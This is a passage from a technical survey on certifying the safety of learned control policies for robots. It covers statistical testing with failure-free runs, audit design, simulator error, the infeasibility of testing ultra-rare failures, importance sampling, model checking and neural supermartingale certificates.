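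Testing the policy on new runs after training takes far fewer samples. Fifty-nine runs of 1,000 steps each without a failure, 59,000 transitions in total, certify a failure probability of at most 5%. This guarantee is weaker because it averages over starting states, whereas the theorem guarantees safety from every safe state.

### Searching until a policy passes

*Statistical model checking* uses sampled runs to test whether a system meets a formal specification. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this testing into the search for a policy. An *evolution strategy* first makes random changes to a policy's parameters and moves them in the direction that improves the results. A checking procedure then looks for scenarios in which the policy breaks the specification, and any it finds are used to guide further search. If it finds none, the algorithm certifies, with confidence at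 least 1 − δ, that the probability of a scenario in which the policy breaks the specification is at most ε.

A specification can combine several requirements, such as avoiding unsafe states, earning a minimum reward and coping with faulty sensors. One test can cover them all if a run that violates any of them counts as a failure. The zero-failure test has all the properties that Curcio and colleagues require of their checking procedure: it always finishes, any failed runs serve as counterexamples, and a result with no failures supports the certificate.

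Any loop of this kind checks repeatedly, but the guarantee that Curcio and colleagues give for the checking procedure covers one check of a fixed system. After a failed check, the new policy depends on the counterexamples, so the next check needs new scenarios. For δ to cover the whole search, it must also be divided among the checks, as in the series of 72, 86 and 99 runs. Otherwise a search that generates many slightly unsafe policies will eventually produce one that passes by luck.

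Curcio and colleagues tested the algorithm on standard simulated control tasks and report that its policies were competitive with those of leading learning algorithms, although the guarantees took more computing time. They also checked policies from a public collection against safety requirements implied by the policies' own reward functions, and found that most did not satisfy any safety guarantee.

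They write that their policy for the Humanoid task, in which a simulated figure has to walk, guarantees that the figure never falls, whatever its initial state. The method does not support that claim, because a certificate with ε above zero still permits falls in a share ε of scenarios. The same qualification applies to their verified minimum reward of 12,240 on this task.

### An audit of three learned controllers

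In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) audited three controllers on a simulated navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They had trained each controller for 10 million steps with PPO-Lagrangian, a learning algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the expected safety cost.

The audit covered six randomised policies, from three controllers with two settings each. At each step, the program generated either one or four proposals by adding Gaussian noise to the controller's preferred action, and used the first that passed a fixed check. If none passed, it used an action without noise.

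Before the evaluation, Khilji and colleagues specified 256 random seeds, each of which fixed a starting situation. They ran each policy once on each seed. A run succeeded if the robot had no safety cost before it reached its first goal or completed 500 steps.

| Controller | Proposals per step | Successful runs out of 256 | Of which reached the goal | Observed failure rate | Certified upper bound |
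|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 211 | 78 | 17.6% | 30.6% |
| 1 | Four | 210 | 85 | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| 2 | One | 187 | 60 | 27.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | Four | 189 | 59 | 26.2% | 39.2% |
| 3 | One | 205 | 107 | 19.9% | 33.0% |
| 3 | Four | 207 | 106 | 19.1% | 32.2% |

The bounds are 13 percentage points above the observed rates, partly because Khilji and colleagues allowed a total error probability of only 0.1% across all six bounds. For a single policy at 95% confidence, the same method would have added 7.6 points.

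The audit used Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial distribution because some starting situations are more dangerous than others, so the runs did not all have the same failure probability. The inequality only requires the runs to be independent, and it bounds the average failure probability over the 256 chosen situations. The bound therefore does not apply to other starting situations.

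#### Choosing what counts as success

An auditor who defines success after seeing the results can bias a certificate, just as a developer can by picking the best policy. In an earlier study, Khilji and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal before incurring any safety cost, and they could not certify a success probability of 50%. They then used a pilot on 16 seeds to help choose the easier definition. This choice does not invalidate the bounds, because the final audit used different seeds from the earlier study and from development.

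A run counted as successful if the robot incurred no safety cost, even if it ran out of time before reaching the goal, so the bounds don't show how often the controllers complete the task. These timeouts made up most of the successful runs for controllers 1 and 2, and slightly under half for controller 3. No controller reached the goal without a safety cost in more than 107 of 256 runs (42%). A robot that stood still in a safe place would have passed every run. The paper accordingly claims only that the controllers avoid safety costs.

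#### A use for the policy's own noise

The Gaussian noise in the actions allowed Khilji and colleagues to extend the certificate to slightly altered controllers. If someone shifts the controller's preferred action by a small amount, the noise makes most of the same actions possible with almost the same probabilities, so the probability of success can change only a little. If p is the certified success probability before the shift, it is afterwards at least

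Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √κ B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, σ is the size of the noise and κ accounts for the use of several related proposals. B limits the total shift over the run, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at each step.

A total shift of up to 0.02 lowers the certified success probabilities from 60.0–69.4% to 56.0–65.7%. The result covers shifts that depend on earlier events in the run, as long as whoever makes them cannot see the noise in advance. More noise would make the certificate less sensitive to a given shift, but could also make the robot less safe even without a shift.

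## What sampled runs cannot certify, and what more access adds

The 59-run test keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe policy below 5% only if the runs are independent and come from the same conditions as deployment. Vincent and colleagues make both assumptions about their simulator and concede that neither holds exactly in practice. Even if both held, the certificate would cover only the failure rate averaged over starting states, and testing could show only that this rate is below a fairly high limit.

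### One coin for the whole audit

Suppose the two-route robot tosses its fair coin once, when the auditor switches it on, and then takes the same route in all 59 runs. On the cautious route, all the runs are clean with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or 55.3%. On the fast route, the probability is 0.91⁵⁹, or 0.4%. The robot therefore passes with probability

½ × 0.553 + ½ × 0.004 ≈ 0.28

With a new toss before every run, the probability would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The average failure probability is exactly 5% in both cases, so this robot just meets the limit and passing it is not strictly an error. But a robot that picks the fast route with probability 51% exceeds the limit, and with a single toss it still passes 27% of the time.

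A longer test makes the problem worse. The 181-run test that allows four failures passes the robot with the single fair toss about 48% of the time, because it is more likely than a shorter test to pass the cautious route. A robot that draws the motorway route with probability 1/20, once for the whole audit, passes this test about 91% of the time.

The auditor can prevent this by making a fresh draw for each run. She restarts the software each time and supplies the random seed herself, because an operator could pick seeds that lead to the cautious route. If the operator tosses one coin each morning and she cannot control it, she should count only one run per day, so the test takes 59 days.

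Weather causes the same problem, and no choice of seed can solve it. If the robot fails in 1% of runs on dry days and 9% on wet days, and half of all days are wet, an auditor who does all 59 runs on one day again passes the robot 28% of the time. She has to spread the runs over many days or simulate the weather.

A weaker guarantee still holds when all the runs share one coin toss. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys a method that uses earlier outcomes to bound the next one. It requires only that the outcomes be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probabilities. Runs that share a coin toss are exchangeable, although they are not independent. If exactly one of 60 such runs fails, it is equally likely to be any of the 60, so the chance that the first 59 succeed and the last one fails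 is at most 1 in 60. The 60th run must use the same coin toss as the others, so the guarantee does not cover a robot that tosses again before deployment.

### Different conditions in deployment

#### Simulator error

Auditors often test in a simulator because real runs are slow and can be dangerous. If a policy fails in 3% of simulated runs but 5.1% of real ones, it passes the 59-run test in the simulator 17% of the time, more than three times the permitted error rate.

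Vincent and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, so the auditor adds α to her upper bound. To certify a real failure probability of at most 5% with α = 2 percentage points, she must certify at most 3% in the simulator, which takes 99 clean runs. With α = 4 points she needs 299, and with α = 5 points no number of simulated runs is enough.

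Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated walking robot by changing the amount of noise in its starting position after the audit. The bounds kept their intended confidence whenever the change in failure probability was within the allowance, α. Since both the audit and the "real" runs took place in a simulator, the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how large α is for a physical robot. They acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. An auditor could try to measure it with real runs, but 59 real runs without a failure would certify the robot without any simulator.

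Expected costs are more sensitive to simulator error. Here, α limits how much more often real costs exceed any given level than simulated costs do. In a 100-step task, a share α of runs could go from no violations to 100, which adds 100α to the expected number. If α were 0.1 percentage points, this increase alone would reach a limit of 0.1 violations per run.

#### A new environment or a new policy

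A test on the physical robot avoids simulator error, but its result still depends on where the robot was tested. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use. They add that engineers cannot convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability for another, because nobody knows how to measure the stress an environment puts on software.

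One simple change the auditor can handle is a different mix of known conditions, such as more runs from the depot next to the school and fewer from the one on the quiet street. If she has a separate bound for each depot, she can recalculate the average for any split between them, but not for a split that includes a depot she has never tested.

Changes to the policy also invalidate a certificate, even if their purpose is to make the robot safer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A robot that keeps learning after the audit faces the same problem after every update.

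### Requirements that apply at every state

Suppose one run in 1,000 takes the robot into a narrow alley, where it always hits someone. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the failure probability, so the robot can easily pass a test for a 5% limit, even though it breaks the window chance constraint at the alley.

To certify a 5% limit from the alley, the auditor needs 59 passages through it without a failure, which takes about 59,000 runs. In general, if a fraction v of runs reach a state, certifying the limit from that state takes about 1/v times as many runs as certifying it from the starting state. A bound on the whole run is a poor substitute, because if at most 5% of runs fail, the failure probability could still be 50% from a state that 10% of runs reach, and 100% from a state that 5% of runs reach.

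When positions are continuous, the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the auditor cannot certify every state from sampled runs alone. The auditor also has to assume something about how the risk changes between neighbouring states.

Sampled runs also cannot certify requirements with no time limit, because 1,000 steps without a violation don't rule out one at step 1,001. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) write in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* that statistical methods usually apply only if the task ends after a finite time or if some finite number of steps captures all the relevant behaviour.

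### Failures too rare to test for

Airliners are often required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a system whose failure probability must not exceed 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. At that limit, a single unit would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and cost rarely allows more than ten units. To certify with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit,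 the units would have to run without failure for about three times the average wait.

The same arithmetic applies to cars. If the limit is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the auditor needs about 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would take more than 11 years.

Butler and Finelli identify one exception, a system that rarely receives an input but engineers can test quickly. This table shows the expected time until the first failure for the same mission requirement, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

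| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so it gains nothing from this. Slower systems also tend to do more work per input, so Butler and Finelli consider the lower rows optimistic.

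Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the long tests either. *Reliability growth models* predict a program's future failure rate from the failures seen during debugging. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from six programs. For one program, it predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so each later fix improves reliability less.

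*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level. But the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

#### Replacing tests with assumptions

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in reality. The tester corrects for this by weighting each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a child steps in front of the robot in one run out of 100,000, and the limit on the failure probability is one in a million. If the robot can fail only when this happens, it meets the limit as long as it hits the child in at most 10% of those runs. If the tester makes a child step out in every simulated run, 29 clean runs are enough, instead of 3 million.

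This saving depends on knowing how often children step out and on having no other cause of failure. If the robot also fails when sunlight reflects off a wet road, tests with a child in every run may never reveal that problem. Ruling out unknown causes that produce failures in at least one run in a million still takes about 3 million ordinary runs. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for dangers that engineers already understand.

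Prior evidence, such as a good record with similar designs, can also reduce the number of runs needed. A Bayesian auditor assigns probabilities to possible failure rates before the test and updates them afterwards. Suppose she is 90% sure that the robot fails less than once in 10 million runs, and gives the other 10% to a failure rate of one in 1,000. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the higher rate is one in 100,000, which is still ten times the limit, the same runs reduce its probability only from 10% to 9.7%, so almost all of her confidence comes from what she believed before the test.

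An auditor with no prior beliefs about a system's failure probability might treat every value as equally likely. After 1,000 clean runs, she should give only about even odds that the next 1,000 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence can let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not ultra-high reliability. New software often controls radically new systems, for which earlier designs offer little evidence.

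The operator could instead deploy a few robots and add more as clean runs accumulate. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation, which leaves operation as a source of evidence. Staged deployment exposes the public to the risk while the evidence is still weak. After n clean runs, the 95% bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, so doubling the total with another n runs could cause up to three failures on average. If each stage is a thirtieth as long as all the earlier runs combined, this limit falls to 0.1 failures per stage, but going from 59 runs to 3 million takes about 330 stages instead of 16. These figures assume that someone records every failure, that conditions stay the same as the fleet grows and that nobody changes the software.

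### What more access adds

#### Seeing the coin

An auditor who sees how the coin lands can estimate each route's failure probability separately, but this hardly reduces the number of runs she needs to estimate the overall failure probability. If she cannot see the coin, her estimate from n runs has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / n, or 0.0475/n. If she makes half the runs on each route, the variance is the average of 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.09 × 0.91, divided by n, or 0.0459/n, which is about 3% lower.

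The main benefit is that she can check a limit on every branch, which a certificate for the average does not cover. If the robot takes the motorway in one run out of 20, she will notice that failures are concentrated there, but she would still need about 1,180 runs in all to get 59 on that route. If she can also set the draw, she can make the robot take the motorway, where it has a 96% chance of failing at least once in two runs.

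#### Starting from chosen states

If the auditor can start the robot in any state, she doesn't have to wait for it to get there. She must also be able to set the robot's memory, since its behaviour may depend on earlier events. Certifying the alley then takes 59 clean runs instead of 59,000, and for a window constraint each run lasts only T steps. To certify 1,000 states at once with an overall error probability of 5%, she needs 193 clean runs from each, or 193,000 short runs in total.

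For continuous states, she still needs an assumption about the states between those she tests. If moving the starting position by a metre changes the failure probability by at most 1 percentage point, certifying at most 4% at one position guarantees at most 5% everywhere within a metre of it. That takes 74 failure-free runs per position, and more per position if she tests several. The assumption is hard to justify, because a small change in position can determine whether the robot clears an obstacle.

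Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties*, use a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* to predict simulation results for untested conditions. The tester chooses conditions such as an aircraft's weight, and each simulation returns a number that measures how comfortably the system met its requirement. The model predicts this number from results at nearby conditions, so it doesn't need repeated runs at every setting. It also shows where its predictions are least certain, which helps the tester choose the next simulation. In three case studies, choosing simulations this way reduced prediction error by up to 35% compared with other ways of choosing. The method assumes that results at each setting follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread everywhere, and its measure of confidence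 is an approximation, so it is better at finding dangerous conditions than at certifying that none exist.

#### Checking a model of the system

If the auditor has the policy and a mathematical model of the system, she can calculate a bound instead of estimating one. *Model checking* does this by examining all possible behaviours of the model. If the model has finitely many states, model checking can calculate the failure probability backwards from the last step, as dynamic programming does.

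Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to neural-network controllers with continuous states. They group states into boxes and, for each box, calculate a region that includes everywhere its states could lead. Taking the worst case at each step gives an upper bound on the risk from every starting state in the box. For example, suppose a robot is between 1 and 2 metres from a kerb and each braking command fails 10% of the time. If the robot is closer than 1.5 metres, one failure takes it over the kerb, but otherwise two failures in a row are needed. A bound for the whole interval must be at least 10%, even though the risk is only 1% in the farther half. Splitting the interval at 1.5 metres gives each half its own bound. The method requires a known model of the environment and a deterministic policy.

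#### Supermartingale certificates

A *supermartingale certificate* can prove a bound without a time limit. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state, with larger numbers for states closer to danger. To prove that the robot reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least ρ, V must never be negative and must meet three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
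- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- Until the robot reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ), the average value of V at the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

The proof uses the same gambler argument as Wald's sequential test. A quantity that starts at 1, falls on average and never becomes negative has at most a 1 − ρ chance of ever reaching 1/(1 − ρ). Because the quantity falls steadily on average, the robot cannot wander for ever without reaching either the target or that level.

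For example, suppose the pavement consists of numbered strips, with the road at 0 and the robot's destination at 10. The robot starts on strip 3. At each step it moves one strip away from the road with probability 90% and one strip towards it with probability 10%. Let V be 1 on strip 3, 8 on strip 2, 64 on strip 1 and 512 on the road, and divide by 8 for each strip farther away. From strip 2, the average next value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 64 = 7.3, which is less than 8. From every other strip between the road and the destination, V also falls by 8.75% on average. The chance of ever entering the road is therefore at most 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. The true chance is about 0.14%. The proof requires looking only one step ahead from each strip, without any simulated runs.

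For a neural-network controller, finding V by hand is impractical. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a second neural network to represent V. A verifier then checks the conditions on a grid of points and extends the result to the space between them using a limit on how fast the functions can change. If a condition fails, the verifier either refines the grid or returns the failing points for further training.

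High probabilities make this difficult because V must rise steeply. For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 in the starting states to 1 million in the unsafe ones, so the grid must be very fine. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which rises only from 0 to about 14. They also calculate tighter limits on how fast the networks can change. The table shows the highest probability they verified on each benchmark and the average time it took.

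| Benchmark | Dimensions of the state | Verified probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

Certifying 99.9999% by sampling would take about 3 million runs with no violations. An earlier version of the supermartingale method, which Badings and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, took 721 seconds to verify 80% on the pendulum and could not reliably verify 90% within half an hour. The new method still scales poorly with the number of dimensions. In preliminary tests with four dimensions, it verified 99.99% within 90 minutes for only five of ten random seeds.

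Longer tasks also need stronger guarantees. Žikelić and colleagues divide a complex task into simpler ones and prove a minimum probability of success for each. If ten parts in sequence each have a guaranteed success probability of 99%, the guarantee for the whole task is only about 90%. They therefore proved that the same kind of certificate implies a higher probability of success than earlier work had shown.

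These certificates apply to deterministic policies, but an auditor can use them for a mixed policy by certifying each branch and averaging the bounds, weighted by the probability of drawing each branch. In Badings and colleagues' method, training changes the policy while searching for V, so the operator has to deploy the altered policy. To certify a policy exactly as submitted, an auditor would have to switch off that part of the training, which may make a certificate harder to find.

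The proof also applies only to the model. If the real robot's failure probability could be 0.1 percentage points higher than the model's, proving a failure probability of one in a million for the model guarantees only about 0.1% for the robot. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to model errors for future work.
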